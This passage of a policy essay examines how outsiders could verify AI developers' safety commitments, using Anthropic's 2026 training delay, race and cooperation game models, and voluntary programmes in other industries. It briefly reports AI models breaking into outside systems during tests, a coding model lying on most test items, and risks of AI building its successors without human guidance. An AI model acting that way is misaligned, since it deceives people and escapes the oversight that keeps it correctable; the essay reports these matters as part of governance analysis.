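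2. Use contracts and invoices to list every cluster that Anthropic owns or rents. The list should include the highly restricted clusters that, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has set up for its most sensitive models.
3. Go through the job records from 1 November until pretraining starts, and ask engineers to explain every job above an agreed size.
4. Compare the chip-hours in those records with the amounts that cloud companies billed. A large gap would suggest missing jobs.
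5. Once the model is finished, trace it back through its saved copies to the earliest one. If that copy dates from December, pretraining began early.

If nothing suspicious turned up, outsiders could be fairly confident that Anthropic had waited. A reviewer could still do the last step a year later, as long as the company had kept the files. As of early December 2026, the public has only Anthropic's statement, and the verdict is "cannot be determined".

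The planned date is harder to establish because a company can write a schedule at any time. The best public evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed five weeks before the essay, in which it told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did change its schedule.

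However, the reported passage gives no original date. NDTV described the delay as a pause of more than a month that had already happened. If so, it was either a separate delay or the first part of a longer one, and November was already a revised date. The stated reasons also differ slightly, because the prospectus mentioned the theft of model weights and intellectual property, and the essay added alignment. The prospectus and the essay most likely describe the same decision, but only Anthropic's internal records could confirm it.

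The most convincing records would show preparations that nobody would make for appearances:

- an approved schedule from before the decision, with a start date in November
- chips that Anthropic had reserved for the run, and a record of what they did instead
- a settled dataset and completed trial runs by early November
- messages in which engineers learned of the change and rearranged their work.

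The most important thing to check is when the chips were available. Anthropic made a real sacrifice if it had a cluster ready for November and gave it other work, but the November date meant little if the cluster was not due until January. The reviewer should also compare planned and actual start dates for earlier runs. If the last four started five weeks late on average, for ordinary technical reasons, then a run scheduled for mid-November would likely have started in the second half of December even without a pause.

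### The 14-day wait

Under its third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the measure a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human guidance. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

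Outsiders cannot see when training ends or when a research job first uses the new model. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has not announced any check on the 14-day wait or any log of which jobs used the model. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories and which models advance the frontier. The start of the wait also needs to be defined, because researchers can use saved copies of a model before its training is complete. If they had already used those copies for a month, a two-week wait after training would make little difference.

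This promise is easier to enforce than one about a training date, because Anthropic could set up its software to block the new model from every capability research job until the fifteenth day and log each exempt use. An embedded evaluator would then have to confirm that the block was on and read a sample of the exempt jobs. Some of those jobs would be hard to classify, since a better method for finding a model's errors can also make the model more capable.

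### Pauses that bind and pauses that cost nothing

A pause binds if the company would otherwise have gone ahead. Let *P* be the planned start, *R* the date on which the company would have been ready if safety were no obstacle, and *A* the actual start. The delay that the pause caused is:

*A* − max(*P*, *R*)

Suppose a company planned to start a training run on 15 November but started it on 1 January. It can announce a delay of 47 days, and if everything was ready on 15 November, the pause caused all of it. If a late delivery of chips would have held up the run until 20 December anyway, the pause caused only 12 days of the delay, and if the chips were not due until 1 January, it caused none. Time spent on safety counts as part of the pause, so if Anthropic could have used ordinary clusters in November but chose to wait for more secure ones, the pause did delay the run.

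Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic gave up nothing by pausing. It might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of their training. No public information rules this out. The best evidence against it is that Anthropic reassigned staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many came from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic would hardly have needed to move so many of its best people if it only wanted to fill a gap in its schedule. Mathur's report that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues is weaker evidence, since the company could have fixed them while training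 continued.

A pause can also constrain a company and still have little effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He also estimates that a 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would push it back by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the wait, the least publicized measure, could matter more than the pretraining delay that made the headlines. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, but he was referring to Anthropic's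 position in the race, so the estimates don't contradict him.

OpenAI's September pause avoids the problem of the original plan because the company interrupted work already under way. Its job records should show large runs stopping around 20 September and restarting on 1 October, so checking the pause doesn't require guessing what would have happened without it. However, OpenAI is still the only source for both dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

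Some independent evidence supports OpenAI's account of its security work during the pause. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers have since published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. This evidence does not show that training had stopped. The tests used teams of AI agents, so OpenAI's computers were not idle during the pause.

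After Anthropic's summer pause, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A developer could move towards this by registering its training schedule before it has any delay to announce. It could give its evaluators a dated copy, or publish a digital fingerprint of it that reveals nothing until the company releases the schedule. If it later postponed a run, it could prove what the original date was. A company might register dates it never expected to meet, so evaluators would have to compare several schedules with what happened before they trusted the next one.

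## Telling competitive pressure apart from other causes

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it delayed a training run, though none of its promises required this. Its rivals were close behind both times, so competition alone can't explain why it acted differently. To judge how much competition does explain, an outsider needs to know how it would affect whether a company keeps a promise, and what evidence that would leave.

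### Why a promise can fail when both sides want it kept

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to hold back new models until their safeguards are ready. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first:

| | B keeps the promise | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A and B each gain one point by dropping the promise, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if both had kept it.

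Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a general version of this table to find what makes cooperation easier. A developer has more reason to keep its promise if it trusts its rival to do the same, if it would benefit more from mutual restraint, or if it would lose less by being the only careful one. It also has more reason if it would gain less from exploiting a careful rival, or if a race in which nobody is careful would leave everyone worse off. A close race makes cooperation harder, mainly because developers then gain more from exploiting a careful rival.

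Developers release models again and again, so one that breaks a promise now may lose its rival's cooperation later. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. If both keep their promises forever, each gets a total of 3/(1 − δ). If A secretly drops its promise, and B notices after *k* rounds and then drops its own for good, A gets 4 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that. Its total is (4 − 3δ^*k*)/(1 − δ), so keeping the promise pays if:

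δ^*k* ≥ 1/3

δ has to be at least 0.33 if B notices after one round, about 0.76 if B notices after four, and about 0.91 after twelve. Slow detection therefore weakens a promise even if both developers would prefer that everyone keep it. Anthropic's missing filters on its feedback platforms went unnoticed for about eleven months. That was an accident, but a deliberate breach might have stayed hidden as long.

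Raising the payoff for dropping the promise alone from 4 to 5 also raises the required δ for a four-round lag, from 0.76 to 0.84. Developers may also doubt that later rounds will matter. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a game played only once, in which the threat of losing future cooperation has little effect.

In an assurance game, each developer prefers to keep its promise as long as the other does. The game in the table becomes an assurance game if the 4 changes to 2, for example because customers punish a reckless release. If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of 3*p* from keeping its own and 1 + *p* from dropping it, so it should keep the promise if *p* is at least one half. A developer in this game breaks its promise only if it doubts that its rival will keep its own, so credible evidence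 of what the rival is doing can be enough to prevent a breach. In the prisoner's dilemma, such evidence helps only if a breach also has consequences.

Outsiders can rarely tell from a company's statements whether it is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A company in an assurance game is sincere when it says "We would slow down if the others did," but a company in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say the same thing and then race ahead even if the others slow down.

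### Races with a finishing line

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a single race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is:

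*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the leader's advantage over the second team, and *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 (teams don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

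Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous because the leader's advantage tends to shrink. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 83% for two teams and 92% for five. The chance is 75% for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities.

This last result differs from that of the repeated game, in which better information supports promises, because the two involve different kinds of information. Knowing whether a rival is keeping its word helps developers keep theirs, but they may take more risks if they know how close the rival's capabilities are to their own. An outside evaluator should therefore be able to report a breach without revealing how capable a company's unreleased models are.

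Neither model fits AI companies closely. Armstrong and colleagues assume one race, one winner and one possible disaster, whereas AI companies sell competing products at the same time and an accident at any of them could do harm. Their model also assumes that every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount, though some safeguards barely slow a company down. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, acknowledge that companies cooperate to varying degrees and may neglect safety without intending to. They add that if an agreement is unclear, it may be hard to tell whether a company has broken it, so a rival doesn't know when to retaliate. This is a serious problem for voluntary safety commitments, because the verdict on whether a company kept them is so often "cannot be determined". They also assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, which may not exist.

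Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, rejects the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause by one developer as an opportunity. That alone is consistent with the dilemma, where a rival's restraint is always an opportunity. But the dilemma no longer applies if those companies prefer an open race even to everyone slowing down, perhaps because they think the danger is small or because they are behind, since a threat to end cooperation would then not change their behavior.

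### Four tests of cause

Four kinds of evidence can help to show whether competition caused a decision.

| Evidence | What would point to competition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own account | Its leaders cite rivals, especially where this embarrasses them | Blaming rivals is convenient for a company that wanted the change anyway |
| Timing | The company decided soon after a rival's release | Releases are so frequent that almost every decision follows one |
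| The size of its lead | The company is more careful when it is further ahead | Public rankings leave out unreleased models |
| The cost it bore | The company keeps cheap promises and drops expensive ones | An expensive safeguard may also be impossible |

The timing test needs care because model releases are frequent. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. If it had spaced them evenly, every day in that period would have been within about eight days of a Google release, without counting other companies' releases.

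### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Competition is central to Anthropic's own account of the change. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its announcement gave three reasons together: the thresholds were too unclear to prove the danger to others, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements alone.

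Karnofsky describes the rewrite as primarily a correction of design flaws. Some of those flaws have nothing to do with rivals, so Anthropic could have wanted to fix them even if it had no competitors. For example, the old policy's focus on stopping the theft of model weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary security work. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

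Competition is harder to rule out as a cause for the pause commitment. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standards by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. He thought doing either would be a bad idea for Anthropic, but might be a good one if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. His view is the closest thing to direct evidence of what Anthropic would have done without competitive pressure. If a requirement is unreasonable only because rivals won't stop, competition is still part of the explanation, even if the requirement is called a design flaw.

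Anthropic's other two reasons also depend partly on competition. Unclear thresholds made it harder for a pause to persuade other companies and governments to act, and weak government action left those companies free to continue. A developer with no rivals could have paused on suspicion alone. Government inaction also does little to explain why the change came when it did, since Karnofsky writes that it was not news to Anthropic that adequate regulation was unlikely.

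Karnofsky's most valuable testimony is his admission that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He had little to gain by revealing this, which makes it more credible than a general complaint about reckless rivals.

There are still reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. Another recalled that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If so, the company has changed how it describes the promise, which is a reason to scrutinise its explanation for dropping it too. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which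 summarises a TIME article, reports that the board's vote was unanimous, so there is no known dissent within the board to compare with that explanation.

The timing does not link the decision to any particular release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro only days before Anthropic published the new policy, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex earlier that month, but Karnofsky had already been pushing for the change for about a year. If competition was a cause, it acted as constant pressure rather than a sudden shock.

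Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had expected this outcome. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites their July 2024 argument that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. They made this prediction 19 months in advance, which is some evidence for their explanation, though Karnofsky says he had also expected large revisions, for reasons unconnected with investors.

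What Anthropic kept and what it gave up fit a competitive explanation well. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found manageable, and gave up the promise that, in Karnofsky's words, could have been "extremely damaging to the company". The very highest standards may have been impossible to meet, which would be a different explanation, but Karnofsky objected to the other higher standards largely because of how much Anthropic would have had to slow down.

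A single decision can't show whether Anthropic is more careful when it is further ahead. Williams and Freund explain that the new policy makes stronger measures depend on a clear lead or on similar action by competitors, but this only states what the company intends to do. Two earlier decisions show what it did.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude but kept testing it instead of releasing it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME estimated that Anthropic's decision had probably cost it billions of dollars. Competition was much tighter by February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release while they ran more tests. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025),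 relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the tests took almost a week. At the time, Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion.

The delays shrank from months to days as rivals caught up, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict. But Anthropic ended the 2025 delay because tests showed the AI system was less dangerous than staff had feared, so waiting longer would have achieved little. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the November 2026 delay doesn't fit the pattern.

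The evidence suggests that Anthropic probably would not have dropped the pause without competitive pressure. The evidence that competition caused the rest of the rewrite is much weaker. Risk reports and public goals, for instance, address problems that a company without rivals would also have had.

### Why Anthropic delayed training in November

Competition would normally push a company to start training sooner, so it can't easily explain why Anthropic waited. It may explain why the company waited only six weeks. It may also have given Anthropic a reason to make the announcement, if the company hoped to win customers, staff or political support by appearing careful.

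Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, before Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Neon therefore can't have caused that decision, even though Anthropic announced its delay twelve days after Neon's release. Neon did give Anthropic more to lose by sticking to the decision.

Neon was mainly a competitor on price. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave it 61 on a general index of ability, one point more than Google's previous model. Only OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher. The comparison was worse for Anthropic in coding:

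| Model, used as a coding agent | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

A customer could therefore get about the same result from Google for roughly half the price. Google made the model available to businesses and paying subscribers the same day (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

Price gaps of this size give customers a reason to move their spending, but a shift over a few days or weeks is very weak evidence about the effect of the delay. It could reflect Neon's launch, temporary discounts or companies trying out a new product. The model that Anthropic postponed would not have been on sale in November even without the delay. If the delay costs the company customers, the loss should appear months later, when that model reaches the market after its competitors instead of before them.

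Anthropic's share price is no better a guide. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. This does not establish that investors reward caution. The company had listed only on 19 November, so nobody knew how much its shares moved on an ordinary day. Investors could already have read about a delay in the prospectus, and Amodei's essay contained much else, including proposals for laws that would bind competitors. At most, the rise shows that the announcement did not cause an immediate collapse in the share price.

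It is unclear whether Anthropic's lead was large enough for the race models to predict its delay. Public rankings placed the company second in a close race, where the race models would predict little caution. But rankings cover only released AI models, and METR had recently found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic believed that its unreleased models put it further ahead, the delay would fit the race models.

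Several other explanations remain:

- **Security and safety incidents.** Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests, and contractors had gained access they should not have had. Amodei denied that any specific incident or concern lay behind the delay, but a series of failures could still have made the company more careful. Security is also the reason given in both the prospectus and the essay, which makes it the best supported.
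- **The public listing.** Anthropic raised $81 billion from it, so the company could better afford to lose a few weeks than when it depended on its next private investor. The need to persuade investors beforehand should have worked the other way, because a delay is usually bad news.
- **Reputation and politics.** Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the laws he proposed. A developer that asks for limits on everyone looks more sincere if it has accepted some itself.

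These motives are compatible, and public evidence can't separate them. But competitive pressure did not stop Anthropic from announcing a delay it described as costly. This is evidence that the company will sometimes restrain itself, but not that it keeps promises under pressure, since it had made no promise to delay.

### Does restraint spread?

Amodei responds to the race models by arguing that competition can also raise standards. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", one company adopts a responsible practice and attracts staff, customers or good publicity as a result, so its rivals copy the practice. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them.

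The payoff table shows when a race to the top could work. Suppose keeping a promise brings a developer an extra reward *r* in recruits and reputation. If its rival is careful, the developer gets 3 + *r* for keeping the promise and 4 for dropping it. If its rival is not careful, it gets *r* for keeping the promise and 1 for dropping it. Any reward above 1 makes keeping the promise the better choice in both cases. If a developer gives up more by being careful than it does in the table, the reward has to be larger too. The race to the top should therefore spread a practice much more easily when developers give up little by adopting it.

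Rivals have adopted some of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and nine more companies had followed by early 2026. Some rivals also introduced filters for questions about biological weapons. But METR, with Karnofsky's help, had also been promoting such frameworks to the industry, and the Seoul summit gave companies a deadline, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. OpenAI's framework is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than most because OpenAI published it before the summit.

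Access for outside evaluators spread faster. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. Later that month, the White House Accord committed six companies to external auditors or evaluators. So far, though, METR's access at Anthropic goes further than anything the other companies have announced.

Frameworks have proved easier to copy than to follow when they get in the way of a release. Gallagher, who draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes three cases:

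- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with a High cybersecurity rating, and acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and required the missing safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability.
- Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, and the score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6%, from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a material improvement. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones.
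- xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher attributes this pattern to competition, and she may be right. Keeping the commitments would have put the companies at a disadvantage, but none of them mentioned a rival in the explanations she reports. Carelessness or a narrow reading of the rules could have led to the same conduct.

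OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were also expensive acts of restraint, but they followed its own failures and a threshold in its own framework, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic's example spread. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 plainly failed to prevent a race. It is too early to tell whether any competitor will match the delay of November 2026. Weaker promises can also spread by example, and Williams and Freund fear this will happen after Anthropic's rewrite.

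Amodei says that the race to the top works better for a leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the deeper objection that by staying ahead to keep its influence, Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first does not justify the second, because even the best current practices are inadequate and, as Amodei admits, a company can raise standards from second place. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He considers the record mixed on Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission.

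The race to the top has the least effect on developers who do not want the industry to slow down at all. Karnofsky believes some such companies are close to the frontier, though he declines to name them. Semafor reported in February 2026 that even the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two developers that favour caution, had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Amodei now supports a slower pace, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

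Anthropic promises to match its competitors' overall protection, and to delay if necessary, only if all of its closest competitors have strong safety measures. If even one of them refused to adopt such measures, the promise would not take effect, though Anthropic would still have to try to copy any better safeguard available at similar cost.

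## The record of voluntary programmes in other industries

AI companies' record is too short to show how voluntary promises usually turn out, but other industries have made similar promises for decades. In some of these industries, the law requires companies to report results, such as how much of each toxic chemical a plant releases, so researchers can compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that didn't.

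### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, therefore made the programme a condition of membership.

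Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Like many frontier safety frameworks, the codes required companies to have procedures but let them choose their own targets. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Each company graded its own progress every year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

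*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. The study weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members.

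Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.8. The gap was small and no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox in effect compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. They found no sign that membership had helped. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by about 2 points. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it. If so, it did some good that comparing members with non-members would miss.

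The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at members' falling emissions would probably have called the programme a success.

A later, more critical study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

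A safety programme could make pollution worse. King and Lenox suggest that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike. A careless company that feels less outside pressure can then make less effort to limit its pollution.

### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which can create selection bias, because members may differ from non-members before the programme has any effect. Suppose an industry has 100 firms. Fifty will cut emissions by 10% a year whatever happens, because they are replacing old equipment, and the other fifty will cut them by 2%. Half the firms join a programme that has no effect.

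| Who joins | Members' average cut | Non-members' average cut | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fast improvers and 10 slow ones | 8.4% | 3.6% | 4.8 points better |
| 10 fast improvers and 40 slow ones | 3.6% | 8.4% | 4.8 points worse |

The bias can also hide a real benefit. If the programme added 2 percentage points to every member's annual cut in the second case, members would average 5.6% and still look worse than non-members.

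To correct for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join the programme that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it may decide to join, and its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what the Louisiana plant emits. The method fails if Dow also installs in Louisiana the cleaner equipment it develops for New Jersey.

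In the draft, which covered fewer plants, members polluted about 20% more per employee than non-members before the correction and 3% to 5% more after it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the original gap therefore came from the kind of firm that joined. The published estimate of 15.9% is much higher, so the size of the effect remains uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

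The same caution applies to comparisons between AI companies. In the White House scores, members of the Frontier Model Forum did 34 points better than other signatories, but its members include some of the largest developers, which might have scored as well without joining.

### Accidents, and what certification changed

Responsible Care appears to have done better at reducing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar correction to data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but even the lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

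One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant and attracts publicity, whereas a few extra tonnes of emissions cost it little. If so, this is mildly encouraging for AI, because many commitments by frontier developers are meant to prevent rare disasters that would also hurt the developers.

The chemical industry later added outside checks, which it announced in 2002. It made third-party certification mandatory in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Independent auditors visited each company's headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

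Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested the effect of third-party certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, ran the same test for accidents at 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms and also found no significant effect.

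These results are discouraging for the hope that audits alone will make AI companies keep their promises, but there are two possible explanations for them. First, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, reports that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it had reached a particular level of emissions. Second, the law covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988, so members had less left to do voluntarily.

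Certification has had better results elsewhere. Two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. The new Responsible Care certificate was modelled on ISO 14001, so the type of certificate can't fully explain the difference in results. Still, an AI auditor who tests whether a filter was switched on is likely to learn more than one who confirms that the company has a procedure for filters.

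### The dispute over 33/50

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and according to the agency, the country reached the 50% target a year early. But the programme began three years after the baseline, so any cuts made before it existed also counted towards the target.

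The programme was about as voluntary as it could be. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out, and they didn't have to accept individual numerical targets. Their main reward for taking part was good publicity, including certificates from the agency.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined a voluntary programme to cut pollution. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to the programme. Emissions fell between 1991 and 1995, but they found no evidence that a plant's commitment had contributed to the fall.

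Bi and Madhu Khanna (not the Khanna of the previous study) reached the opposite conclusion. They included plants whose parent companies had not joined the programme, and found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants.

Both findings could be right, because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose a company joined for the publicity and ordered all its plants to cut emissions. Vidovic and Khanna would find no difference between that company's committed and uncommitted plants, even though the programme had worked. They chose this comparison to find out what a commitment achieves when a plant gains nothing by making it. Comparing participants with plants at companies outside the programme captures the effect of publicity, but brings back more of the selection problem. Studies that compare whole companies have produced mixed results too, so the EPA's early success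 doesn't show that the promises caused the reductions.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate climate targets show what happens when a promise reaches its deadline and nobody is responsible for checking it. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, looked at 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020:

- 633 companies (61%) reported meeting their targets.
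- 88 (8%) missed a target.
- 320 (31%) had published nothing about the outcome that the researchers could find.

Among companies that reported a result, 88% had met their targets. If the companies that didn't report are included, the true figure could be anywhere from 61% to 92%, and is probably nearer the lower end. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives an example of an unreported target. Finnair, Finland's national airline, didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements that year, but it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

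Companies that missed their targets said little about it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged that the company had fallen short. None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure. News outlets covered three of the companies' failures, and all three companies had already admitted the miss in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

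Companies didn't seem to suffer for missing a target. Share prices and trading volumes hardly reacted, and the researchers found no significant harm to the companies' environmental ratings or media image. By contrast, announcing new targets attracted wide coverage and improved how rating agencies saw the companies.

The study has no comparison group of companies without targets, so it can't show whether the targets reduced emissions. It measures accountability, and AI companies face a better-informed public than the companies in the study did. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment made news around the world, and 60 British lawmakers complained about one late model card from Google. But watchdogs and journalists may lose interest in smaller promises, or in smaller developers, as their numbers grow.

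### The nuclear operators' institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators. The institute rates each plant, and chief executives see how their plants compare with others. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

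The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up the institute with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then carried out its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

Operators also had less to lose by being careful, because government regulation limited competition between them. A plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to a less careful rival. Limited competition also meant that operators could share what they learned from near-accidents. And they had a strong motive to care about safety at each other's plants, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

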